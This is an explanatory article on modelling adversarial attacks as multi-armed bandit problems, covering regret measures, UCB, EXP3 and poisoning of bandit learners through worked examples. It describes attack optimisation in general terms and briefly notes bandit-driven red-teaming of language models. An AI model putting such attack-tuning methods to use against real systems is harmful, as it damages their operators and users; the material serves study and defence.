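# Adversarial attackers that learn by bandit feedback, and the regret they can guarantee

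## What does it mean for an attacker to face a bandit problem?

In an adversarial attack on a machine-learning system, an attacker deliberately changes something the system receives, such as an image, a product rating, a radio signal or a record in its training data. The system is called the victim, and the change is called a corruption. An attacker with full knowledge of the victim could work out the most damaging corruption in advance. Many attackers lack that knowledge and can only try a corruption, watch what the victim does and try again. Whenever they try a weak corruption, they miss a chance to use a stronger one that might have worked. Statisticians model this situation as a multi-armed bandit problem and use regret to measure how much the attacker loses by not knowing the best corruption from the start.

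### The bandit problem

The name "bandit problem" comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out at different rates. The original motivation was a doctor who has several treatments for a disease, does not know which works best, and must pick one for the next patient.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic bandit problem, in which an algorithm chooses among $K$ options, called arms, in each of $T$ rounds. Each arm has its own fixed probability distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, which the algorithm does not know. In each round, the algorithm picks one arm, receives a reward drawn from that arm's distribution, and does not see what rewards the other arms would have given. This is called bandit feedback. A news site that shows a visitor one headline gets bandit feedback, because it can't observe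 whether the visitor would have clicked a different one. An investor who buys one stock a day gets more feedback, because the prices of all the other stocks are public.

Bandit feedback forces a trade-off. An algorithm that always picks the arm with the best record so far (exploitation) may never find out that another arm is better if that arm happened to do badly in its first few tries. An algorithm that keeps testing every arm (exploration) loses reward by picking arms despite good evidence that they are poor.

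Write $\mu(a)$ for the average reward of arm $a$ and $\mu^*$ for the highest average among the arms. The gap of an arm is $\Delta(a) = \mu^* - \mu(a)$. If the algorithm picks arm $a_t$ in round $t$, its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Each pick of arm $a$ adds $\Delta(a)$ to the total. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$. The average loss per round then tends to zero, and in the long run the algorithm does about as well as one that knew the best arm from the start. (The best single arm is the simplest thing to compare with, though for some attackers it is the wrong one.)

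### An attack in bandit form

In a bandit formulation of an attack, each available corruption is an arm. The reward is 1 if the attack succeeds in that round and 0 if it fails, or some finer measure of the damage. The victim's response determines the reward distribution. Each corruption has some probability of working on this victim, which the attacker does not know.

*Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explicitly treats an attack as a bandit problem. The target is a model that several organisations run jointly. Each organisation, or client, holds different information about the same cases, condenses it into a list of numbers and sends the list to a central server, which combines the lists and returns a prediction. The attacker has access to the communication channels but can tamper with only a few at a time. If it can corrupt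 $m$ of the $M$ clients, it has $\binom{M}{m}$ possible sets of clients to choose from, and each set is an arm. In each round the attacker picks a set, alters those clients' messages for a batch of cases, and receives as its reward the share of the batch on which the attack succeeded. It works out how to alter the messages separately in each round, so an arm can specify only part of an attack and leave the rest to another method. The number of arms also grows quickly, and choosing three clients out of twenty already gives 1,140.

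The attacker usually also spends power or money, or risks discovery, when it makes a corruption, and the reward can take this into account. An early example, *Jamming Bandits* (Amuru, Tekin and colleagues, 2014), rewards a radio jammer with the amount by which the error rate it causes exceeds a set target, divided by the power it uses.

To treat an attack as a bandit problem, the attacker must be able to tell whether an attempt worked. The jammer did this by listening for the acknowledgements that the receiver sent back. At least in the basic model, a corruption's chance of success must also stay the same from one round to the next.

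### Three corruptions and a thousand rounds

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 rounds and three corruptions that succeed with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. If it knew these probabilities, it would use the third corruption every time and expect 600 successes. If it picks at random, it expects about 433, so its regret is about 167. This regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the attacker never learns which corruption works best.

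A better plan is to try each corruption 100 times and then use the one with the best record for the remaining 700 rounds. The trials add $100 \times 0.4 + 100 \times 0.1 = 50$ to the regret. The weakest corruption has practically no chance of having the best record after the trials. The second best finishes ahead of the best about 8% of the time, because the observed difference between their success rates has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Choosing it by mistake loses $700 \times 0.1 = 70$ successes, which adds about 5 to the regret on average. The total is about 55, a third of the regret of choosing at random.

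Trying each corruption 100 times was not the best choice. With 30 tries of each, testing adds only 15 to the regret, but the chance of a wrong pick rises to about 22%, which adds about 20, for a total near 35. With 200 tries of each, the total is about 101, nearly all of it from testing. But the attacker can tune the number this way only if it knows the gap between the two best corruptions, which is what it is trying to find out. Slivkins gives a number of tries per arm that doesn't require knowing the gap. It is of order $(T/K)^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$, or about 92 here if the unspecified constant is taken as 1. Regret then grows no faster than $T^{2/3}(K \log T)^{1/3}$.

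Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give a general upper bound on the regret of this explore-then-commit rule. With 100 tries per corruption, the bound is about 76, while the actual regret is about 55. Some gap is normal because the bound must also hold in unfavourable cases.

A penalty for using a corruption can change which arm is best. In the same example, if each use of the third corruption carries a penalty equivalent to 0.15 successes and the others carry no penalty, the third's net reward falls to 0.45 and the second becomes the best arm. Low regret also doesn't mean that an attack is dangerous. If all three corruptions succeeded with probability 0.01, every way of choosing among them would have zero regret and yield about ten successes.

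### Rules that adapt to the evidence

A fixed testing phase doesn't adjust to results as they come in. After 30 tries of the weakest corruption, the attacker can almost certainly rule it out, so the next 70 tries of it are wasted. Under the rules that follow, the attacker uses each new result to decide what to try next.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule tracks each arm's average reward so far and a margin of uncertainty that shrinks as the arm is tried more. In Slivkins's version the margin after $n$ tries is $\sqrt{2 \log T / n}$, wide enough that the arm's true average almost certainly lies within that distance of the observed average. Adding the margin to the observed average gives the arm's upper confidence bound, and subtracting it gives the lower confidence bound. In each round the rule picks the arm with the highest upper bound. An arm can have the highest upper bound because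 it has done well or because it has had few tries, so a single formula handles both exploitation and exploration. A related rule, Successive Elimination, rotates through the arms and permanently drops any arm whose upper bound falls below another's lower bound. Both rules assume that each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

The guarantee for UCB comes from bounding how often it picks each inferior arm. When it picks an inferior arm $a$, that arm's upper bound is at least as high as the best arm's, which is at least $\mu^*$. The upper bound of $a$ is also at most $\mu(a)$ plus twice the margin. The gap $\Delta(a)$ is therefore at most $2\sqrt{2 \log T / n}$, so $a$ cannot have had more than about $8 \log T / \Delta(a)^2$ tries. Each try adds $\Delta(a)$ to the regret, so the arm contributes regret of order $\log T / \Delta(a)$. Summing this over the inferior arms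 gives the first of the two standard rates.

For the corruption that succeeds half the time, $8 \log T / \Delta^2$ is about 5,500 tries, but the attacker has only 1,000 rounds, so the logarithmic bound is true but not useful. When gaps are this small, a bound that doesn't depend on them is more useful. Picking an arm with a tiny gap adds little regret however often the attacker does it, and balancing this against the logarithmic bound gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT \log T}$.

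No algorithm can do much better than that on every problem. Among $K$ arms, at least one gets no more than $T/K$ tries. That is too few to distinguish a success probability of $1/2$ from one of $1/2 + \sqrt{K/T}$, and confusing the two for $T$ rounds adds about $\sqrt{KT}$ to the regret. This second standard rate is about 55 for three arms and 1,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

Thompson sampling uses randomness instead of a margin. For each arm, it starts by treating every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then revises this distribution after each success or failure. In each round, it draws one value at random from each arm's distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few tries has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes the highest and the arm is tried again. Like UCB, the rule relies on success probabilities that stay fixed. *Regret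 Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) reports that its regret is essentially the same as UCB's, even if the initial distribution is wrong.

EXP3 does not assume that rewards come from fixed distributions. The rewards can follow any sequence, including one that an opponent has designed to mislead. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that an opponent who can predict a deterministic rule's next pick can make that arm fail and another succeed, so that regret reaches at least half the number of rounds. EXP3 therefore picks at random, with probabilities that favour the arms with the smallest estimated losses so far. It observes only the loss of the arm it picked, so it estimates that arm's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of the pick, and it enters zero for the other arms. These estimates are correct on average. An arm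 with an estimated total loss of $L$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\eta L}$, where $\eta$ controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in loss. With a suitable $\eta$, regret is at most $\sqrt{2TK \ln K}$ in expectation, which is about 81 for the three corruptions. The bound holds even if the corruptions' chances of success drift over time, provided that the drift does not depend on the attacker's own picks.

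People who attack systems to find their faults already use bandit algorithms. *RedTWIZ* (2025), for instance, treated strategies for attacking language models as arms and compared UCB with Thompson sampling.

### Whose bandit is it?

Papers on attacks use the vocabulary of bandits for two situations. In the work of Yao and colleagues, the attacker uses the bandit algorithm. In many other papers, the victim does. For example, a website uses UCB or something similar to decide what to show its visitors, and an attacker feeds the algorithm false results. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of click fraud. A bot keeps making searches that bring up a certain ad and never clicks on it, so the ad looks unpopular and a competitor's ad gains. The arms are ads, the rewards are clicks, and the regret is the advertising platform's,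 while the attacker has no arms of its own and may have nothing to learn.

The term "adversarial bandit" adds to the confusion because the "adversary" is whoever sets the rewards. When an attacker runs EXP3, an adversarial bandit algorithm, the adversary in this sense is the victim.

The attacker's regret also differs from the victim's. An attacker wants its own regret to be small and the victim's to be large, but neither determines the other. In the example, an attacker that uses the 0.5 corruption for all 1,000 rounds succeeds 500 times, which may be ruinous for the victim, but the attacker's own regret is 100 and grows linearly with the number of rounds.

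Sometimes the attacker and the victim are both bandit learners. *Learning to Attack* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) studies a victim that sees a description of each option, its context, before choosing one (a contextual bandit), and an attacker that distorts those descriptions. Each of the attacker's arms is a setting of three weights that control how it trades effectiveness against the risk of detection. Bandit learners outside recommender systems could also be victims. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes bandit algorithms that select prompts, tools and models inside systems built on language models.

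### Fixed victims and learning victims

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, the US standards agency. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attacks partly by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. Baker Botts' *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a law firm's account of an earlier edition, defines an evasion attack as altering an input to a system already in use, and a poisoning attack as putting corrupted data into a system's training.

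The basic bandit problem fits evasion of a fixed model well. The model's parameters do not change in response to the attack, so a given corruption is as likely to succeed on the next random input as on the last. In *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the victim is a fixed model that classifies the nodes of a network, or whole networks, and the attacker alters the links between nodes. The paper proves that the attacker's regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}\,T^{3/4}$ for a network of $N$ nodes and $T$ queries. This bound is sublinear in $T$, but it guarantees a slower fall in average regret per query than a $\sqrt{T}$ bound would.

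When the victim learns, the attacker's rewards no longer come from fixed distributions, as UCB and Thompson sampling assume. A false click in round 10 stays in the victim's records and can still shift its choices in round 500. A corruption that failed early on may therefore work later because of the ones before it, and one that worked may stop working as honest data accumulates. EXP3's bound also becomes hard to interpret. It compares the algorithm with a single fixed arm on the rewards from the actual history, but Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that an opponent that reacts would have produced different rewards if the algorithm had kept to that arm. Telikani and Gandomi likewise hold that bandit attacks on static models do not carry over directly to victims that make decisions in sequence.

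A bandit learner trains while it operates, so an attacker can poison it without access to an earlier training phase. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) instead considers an attacker that acts before the learner starts, adding fake records to the log the learner will start from, and can do nothing once the learner is running. This attacker does not face a bandit problem itself because it gets only one try. It relies instead on knowing the learner's policy, the clean log and the number of rounds in advance.

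### What the attacker can alter and what it can see

An attacker can interfere with a learner at several points. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), the attacker changes the reward before it reaches the learner. In Liu and Lai's *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020), the attacker changes the action instead. The learner chooses one arm, the environment carries out another, and the learner credits the result to the arm it chose. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) distinguishes both from context poisoning, in which the attacker gives the learner a false description of its options but leaves the true rewards unchanged. Telikani and Gandomi consider context poisoning the hardest to carry out because the attacker has to act before the learner chooses. In reinforcement learning, where an action also affects the situation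 the learner faces next, the attacker can also target the environment itself, an attack that *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists alongside attacks on rewards and actions.

The order of moves also matters. The attacker of Lykouris and colleagues sees the current round's honest rewards and the probability that the victim will pick each arm, but must make its changes before the victim picks. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) calls such an attacker weak, and calls one that acts after seeing the pick strong. A strong attacker doesn't need to change the rewards of arms the victim did not pick. Both works cap the attacker's total changes with a corruption budget $C$, but Lykouris and colleagues count the largest change to any arm in each round, while the later paper counts only the change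 to the reward that the learner receives, so the two budgets are not directly comparable.

| Work | What the attacker alters | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Messages from a limited number of clients | The server's predictions; not the server's model or the other clients' messages |
| Amuru and colleagues | The radio channel | Acknowledgements from the receiver; not the victim's transmission strategy |
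| Telikani and Gandomi | Contexts | True contexts and the victim's picks; not its rewards or parameters |
| *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* | Actions | Contexts, the victim's picks and the rewards |
| Lykouris and colleagues | Rewards, before the pick | Past picks, current honest rewards and the victim's probabilities |
| *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* | Rewards, after the pick | Everything, including the victim's algorithm |
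| *Beyond Reward Suppression* | Records in the starting log | The clean log and the victim's policy; no feedback afterwards |

Bandit methods are most useful to an attacker in a black-box attack, where it doesn't know the victim's internal parameters. How directly it can use them depends on what it can observe. Yao and colleagues' attacker measures its success rate directly from the server's predictions. Telikani and Gandomi's attacker never sees the victim's rewards, so it first has to fit a surrogate model of the victim to the choices it has observed. Any error in that surrogate carries over into the attacker's estimate of which corruptions work.

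## What is the attacker's regret measured against?

An attacker's regret is what a comparison strategy would have gained minus what the attacker gained. In the basic bandit problem, the comparison strategy uses the best corruption in every round, which is a sensible standard if the victim never changes. If the victim changes or reacts, the same attacker can have no regret against one comparison strategy and a great deal against another.

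### The best single corruption

Write $r_t(a)$ for the reward that corruption $a$ would earn in round $t$, and $a_t$ for the corruption the attacker picks. External regret compares the attacker with the best single corruption in hindsight:

$$R_{\text{ext}}(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

If it is small, no single corruption would have done much better on the rewards that came up.

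This figure varies from run to run, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi distinguish two ways of averaging it. Expected regret is the average of the whole expression, so the comparison in each run is with whichever corruption happened to do best in that run. Pseudo-regret fixes the comparison before averaging:

$$\bar{R}(T) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)\right].$$

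Pseudo-regret is never larger than expected regret. Suppose two corruptions each succeed half the time, independently, over 1,000 rounds. The attacker's pseudo-regret is zero whichever corruptions it chooses. Its expected regret is about 9, because the corruption that happens to do better succeeds about 509 times on average, while the attacker succeeds 500 times on average. This gap grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and no algorithm can remove it, which is why the logarithmic bound for UCB applies to pseudo-regret.

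Pseudo-regret can also hide bad runs. If an attacker finishes 200 successes behind a corruption in half its runs and 200 ahead in the other half, its pseudo-regret against that corruption is zero. For this reason, Lykouris and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with high probability. The problem is smaller if the rewards do not depend on the attacker's picks. In that case, according to *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016), a bound on pseudo-regret implies one on expected regret.

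### Varied inputs and changing victims

Some corruptions work on one kind of input and fail on another. If the attacker sees a context $s_t$ before each pick, such as the type of input, a fairer comparison is with the best rule $g$ for choosing a corruption from the context. This gives contextual regret:

$$R_{\text{ctx}}(T) = \max_{g} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(g(s_t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)\right].$$

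A filter might screen equal numbers of texts and images, with one corruption succeeding on 80% of texts and 20% of images, and another doing the reverse. Using either corruption throughout gives about 500 successes in 1,000 rounds, while matching the corruption to the input gives about 800. An attacker with no external regret can therefore have a contextual regret of about 300. Contextual regret also depends on which rules for matching corruptions to contexts are used as the comparison. There are $K^S$ such rules for $K$ corruptions and $S$ contexts, and a small regret against a few simple ones is a weaker result than a small regret against all of them.

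The same loss can occur over time. Suppose the filter's operator replaces it halfway through, and the success rates of the two corruptions swap from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8. Each corruption still earns 500 overall, but switching at the right moment earns 800. Dynamic regret uses the best corruption in every round as its comparison:

$$R_{\text{dyn}}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \mu_t(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(a_t)\right],$$

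where $\mu_t(a)$ is the average reward of $a$ in round $t$. If it is small, the attacker has kept up with the changes.

That is possible only if the changes are limited. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) add up the largest change in any arm's average from each round to the next and cap the total at a variation budget $V_T$. The smallest dynamic regret that an algorithm can then guarantee is of order $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The swap in the example uses 0.6 of variation, which gives a regret of about 106, ignoring constants. If $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, so does the regret. Less noisy rewards help only in part. Zhang (2026) points out in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that they let an algorithm estimate averages from fewer samples, but it must still check on arms that may have improved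 since it last tried them.

### When the victim reacts

In the example of the replaced filter, the victim would have changed whatever the attacker did. A reacting victim's behaviour depends on the attacker's earlier picks, so the reward in round $t$ becomes $r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$. External regret then takes the form

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t).$$

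As with EXP3's bound, the first sum credits the attacker with the reward for $a$ while the victim reacts to other corruptions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that nobody could bring this situation about. They propose policy regret instead, which compares the attacker with what it would have earned by using $a$ from the start, including the victim's reactions to $a$:

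$$R_{\text{pol}}(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a, \dots, a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)\right].$$

If policy regret is small, the attacker could not have gained much by committing to any one corruption at the outset.

The two measures can recommend opposite behaviour. Suppose an attacker has a loud corruption and a quiet one, and the loud one puts the victim on guard for the next round. The chances of success are:

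| | Loud | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| After a quiet round | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| After a loud round | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The loud attack is better than the quiet one in every round, whatever came before. An attacker that always uses it has no external regret, because switching to the quiet attack in any round would have lowered that round's reward. But the victim is then on guard in nearly every round, and the attacker earns about 200 successes in 1,000 rounds. Always using the quiet attack earns about 500, so the policy regret of always using the loud one is about 300.

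By contrast, an attacker that always uses quiet has external regret of about 400, because loud would have succeeded 90% of the time on its history, even though no strategy can do appreciably better. Every use of quiet adds at least 0.1 to external regret, so an algorithm with sublinear external regret must use quiet in a share of rounds that tends to zero.

How soon this happens depends on the algorithm's bound. Arora, Dekel and Tewari cite a bound of $\sqrt{7TK \ln K}$ on the external regret of EXP3 that holds even against a reacting opponent. With two corruptions and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 99, which still permits quiet in more than half of the rounds. With a million rounds, it is about 3,100, which limits quiet to about 31,000 rounds. The attacker then expects at most about 220,000 successes when it could have had 500,000, so in the long run the guarantee on external regret ensures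 a large policy regret.

An attacker can also lower its external regret by reducing what every alternative would have earned. Suppose one corruption always causes the victim to reject everything in the next round. An attacker that keeps using it earns almost nothing, but on that history every other corruption would have earned almost nothing too. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe such an algorithm as one that learns to make its competitors look bad.

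*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that the conflict can be unavoidable. It constructs an opponent that gives a reward of 1/2 for repeating the same action a third time, 1 for switching after two identical actions, and 0 when the last two actions differed. Never switching is the best plan, but it has linear external regret because switching in any single round would have doubled that round's reward. Any sequence of actions with sublinear policy regret has linear external regret, and vice versa. The paper argues that self-interested opponents are unlikely to behave this way, and it finds no such conflict when both sides use suitably stable learning algorithms.

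Policy regret still uses a fixed option as its comparison, and that can be too easy a standard. If quiet succeeded 0.4 of the time after a loud round instead of 0.1, alternating between the two would earn about 650. Always using quiet would have zero policy regret but earn 150 less than alternating. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeated policy regret, in which the comparison strategy can respond to past play and change over time. Its example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always earns more in the current round but both players do better if both cooperate. Two players who minimise external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. If both start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move, they earn 0.6 each, with linear external regret but sublinear repeated policy regret.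 However, sublinear repeated policy regret is possible only if the comparison strategy does not vary too much and neither it nor the opponent depends too heavily on the distant past.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) uses a variant that measures regret against a fixed policy after the opponent's response to it has settled. An opponent that remembers only the last $m$ policies settles after $m$ rounds of the same one. In the example above, always using quiet then gives a steady 0.5 per round.

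### Committing to a mixture

Stackelberg regret lets the comparison strategy randomise. It comes from games in which a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a random mixture of options, and a follower then chooses its best response. Here the attacker leads. If $u(x, y)$ is the attacker's average reward when it uses mixture $x$ and the victim responds with $y$, the Stackelberg value and regret are

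$$V = \max_{x}\ \max_{y \in BR(x)} u(x, y), \qquad R_{\text{St}}(T) = TV - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t, y_t),$$

where $BR(x)$ is the set of the victim's best responses to $x$. This is the definition in Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, which resolves ties between best responses in the leader's favour. If Stackelberg regret is small, the attacker did almost as well as if it had known the victim's preferences and committed to the best mixture.

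Suppose the victim can inspect its inputs, which lowers its payoff by 0.3 per round. A large corruption raises the attacker's payoff by 1 and lowers the victim's by 1, but inspection stops it completely. A small corruption raises the attacker's payoff by 0.2 whether or not the victim inspects. If the attacker always uses the large corruption, the victim always inspects and the attacker gets nothing. If it always uses the small one, it gets 0.2 per round. The attacker does better by choosing at random each round, using the large corruption just under 30% of the time and the small one otherwise. Inspection then lowers the victim's average payoff, so the victim stops inspecting and the attacker gets about $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$ per round. Over 1,000 rounds, always using the small corruption has zero policy regret, because always using the large one would do no better. Its Stackelberg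 regret is 240, because the random mixture would gain that much more.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that in some games an attacker can earn more than the Stackelberg value $V$ per round by changing its strategy over time, which makes its Stackelberg regret negative. This result applies to victims that favour whichever option has the best record so far, as EXP3 does. If the victim has only two options, as in the inspection example, the attacker's total cannot exceed $VT$ by more than a sublinear amount.

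*Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) combines these comparisons in a contextual Stackelberg regret, which measures the leader against one that could predict each follower's type from the context and play optimally against it.

### When only the final choice counts

An attacker that practises on its own copy of the victim may not care how many practice attempts fail. What matters is the corruption it finally uses. If it settles on corruption $J$ after $n$ tries, its simple regret is

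$$r(n) = \mu^* - \mu(J).$$

A small simple regret means that the attacker's final choice is nearly as good as the best corruption, however badly the practice rounds went. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts a trial of treatments for a severe disease, where every wrong treatment harms a patient, with a test of cosmetic creams before one goes on sale, for which simple regret is the suitable measure.

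In the earlier plan, the attacker tries each of three corruptions 100 times and has an 8% chance of settling on the second best. Its expected simple regret is therefore only 0.008, but the tries add 50 to its total regret.

An algorithm that keeps its total regret low is not ideal for making a final choice, because it uses inferior corruptions too rarely to learn much about them. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz prove that the smaller the upper bound on an algorithm's total regret, the larger the lower bound on its simple regret. For algorithms whose total regret grows logarithmically, such as UCB, simple regret falls no faster than a power of $n$. If the attacker instead tries every corruption equally often, simple regret falls exponentially in $n$. With few tries, however, algorithms designed for low total regret can make the better final choice.

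### Regret, damage and cost

These measures don't capture how much harm an attack does or how much the attacker has to change. When the victim is itself a bandit learner, harm is usually measured by the victim's regret, which applies the basic regret formula to the victim's own arms and picks. The amount of change is measured separately, as the attack cost. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) defines this cost as $\sum_t |X_t - \tilde{X}_t|$, where $X_t$ is the true reward of the victim's pick and $\tilde{X}_t$ is the reward the victim sees after the attack. The paper calculates the victim's regret from true rewards, whereas Lykouris and colleagues use the corrupted ones.

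Consider a website that uses a bandit algorithm to choose an ad for each of 10,000 visitors. Its best ad has a click rate of 0.6, and the attacker wants it to show another ad, with a rate of 0.4. The attacker earns 1 each time this target ad appears and can choose among several settings for its attack. Its regret is measured against the best setting, and each false click report costs 1. Three invented cases show how the quantities come apart:

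| Case | Target ad shown | With the best setting | Attacker's regret | Victim's regret | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All settings are weak; the attacker uses the best | 100 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Some settings are strong; the attacker uses a mediocre one | 6,000 | 9,500 | 3,500 | 1,200 | 300 |
| As above, but it uses the best setting and the target ad's click rate is 0.59 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 0 | 95 | 300 |

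With weak settings, the attacker has learned all it can but does almost no harm, at a high attack cost. The attacker with the mediocre setting has a large regret but does sixty times as much damage. In the last case, the attacker gets nearly everything it wants, but the website loses little because the two ads are almost equally good. The competitor whose ad disappeared also loses, but the victim's regret does not include that loss.

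An attacker can realistically do great damage at low cost. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attacker can make a learner of this type choose a target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, with a total cost that grows only as $\log T$.

Telikani and Gandomi report all three quantities for a single attack. Their attacker's regret is sublinear. Apart from smaller terms, their lower bound on the victim's regret grows with the number of attacked rounds rather than the total number of rounds, so an attacker that acts in 100 rounds out of 10,000 gets a guarantee based on the 100. In the problem statement, the budget limits the total size of the changes, but the algorithm subtracts one from the budget for every attack, whatever its size.

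An attacker's reward can also account for the resources it uses, such as energy in the case of Amuru and colleagues' jammer. Regret then compares the jammer with the best jamming strategy available to someone who knows everything about the victim. Low regret means that the jammer balanced disruption and energy use well, but it does not show how much disruption it caused or how much energy it used.

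### How to read a regret claim

Before a regret bound can serve as a guarantee, it must specify several things. The attack of Yao and colleagues on jointly run models provides an example:

| What the claim must specify | In Yao and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|
| Comparison strategy | The best fixed set of clients to corrupt |
| Unit of a round | One batch of test cases |
| Queries per round | Up to a set limit for each case in the batch |
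| Assumptions about the victim | Each set's success rates are independent draws from a fixed distribution |
| Type of bound | In expectation |

The comparison covers only the choice of clients. The attacker also searches for good alterations to their messages by trial and error, with a limited number of queries. Its regret can therefore be low even if those alterations are far from the best possible.

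How much access the attacker needs depends on what counts as a round. If a batch has 50 cases and the limit is 200 queries per case, one round can take 10,000 queries and 1,000 rounds can take ten million. A victim that blocks users after a few thousand queries would stop this attacker in its first round, before it had learned anything about which clients to choose. Comparing growth rates across papers is therefore misleading unless the units are checked. In the $T^{3/4}$ bound for attacks on graph classifiers, $T$ counts single queries, while in Arora's 2026 paper it counts whole episodes of many steps.

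Whether low regret is possible can depend as much on what the attacker sees as on the assumptions about the victim. For instance, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against a victim with unlimited memory. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader facing a follower whose preferences vary randomly. The leader cannot guarantee sublinear regret if it sees only the follower's response, but it can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic and other factors, if it also learns the follower's type after each round.

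A bound in expectation limits the attacker's average regret over many runs, while a high-probability bound is a figure $R(T, \delta)$ that the regret of a single run exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. In the earlier example with 100 tries of each corruption, the expected regret is about 55, but about 92% of runs end with a regret of 50 and about 8% end with 120 because the attacker settled on the wrong corruption. The high-probability bound is more relevant to an attacker that gets only one run, and with $\delta = 0.05$ it cannot be lower than 120.

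## What can an attacker guarantee when it chooses from a finite list of corruptions?

An attacker has the strongest guarantees when it chooses from a fixed list of $K$ corruptions and the victim never changes. Its regret can then be fairly measured against the best single corruption, and can grow as slowly as $\log T$. How much this helps the attacker depends on the length of the list, the gaps between the corruptions and the resources each round takes.

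### How fast any attacker can learn

UCB keeps regret low only if its confidence bounds are right. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1 differs from its true value by more than $\sqrt{2 \log T / n}$, the margin Slivkins uses, with probability at most $2/T^4$. There are at most $KT$ averages, one for each corruption and number of tries, so all of them stay within their margins with probability at least $1 - 2/T^2$. Regret in the other runs is at most $T$, which adds no more than $2/T$ to expected regret.

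When the margins do hold, the earlier limit on how often UCB tries each inferior corruption gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \lesssim \sum_{a:\,\Delta(a)>0} \frac{8 \log T}{\Delta(a)}.$$

Halving a gap halves the cost of each mistake but quadruples the number of tries the attacker needs to detect it.

A cleverer rule can improve the constant but can't remove the $\log T$. Suppose the best corruption succeeds 60% of the time and another succeeds 50% of the time. After a few tries of the second, the attacker can't rule out that it really succeeds slightly more than 60% of the time. If it did, ignoring it would cost an amount proportional to $T$. The average evidence that each try gives against this possibility is $\mathrm{kl}(0.5, 0.6)$, where

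$$\mathrm{kl}(p, q) = (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-q} + p \ln \frac{p}{q}.$$

After $n$ tries, the chance of being misled is roughly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}}$. Bringing it down to about $1/T$ takes $\log T / \mathrm{kl}$ tries. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi turn this argument into a theorem, originally due to Lai and Robbins. Any rule that does well on every possible list of success probabilities must, in the long run, have regret of at least

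$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta(a)>0} \frac{\Delta(a)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu(a), \mu^*)} \log T.$$

For the earlier example with success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the lower limit is about 84 over a million rounds, and about four-fifths of that comes from telling 0.5 and 0.6 apart. The UCB bound above gives about 1,380. A variant called KL-UCB, which computes its margins from $\mathrm{kl}$, comes as close to the lower limit as its user likes, apart from a constant.

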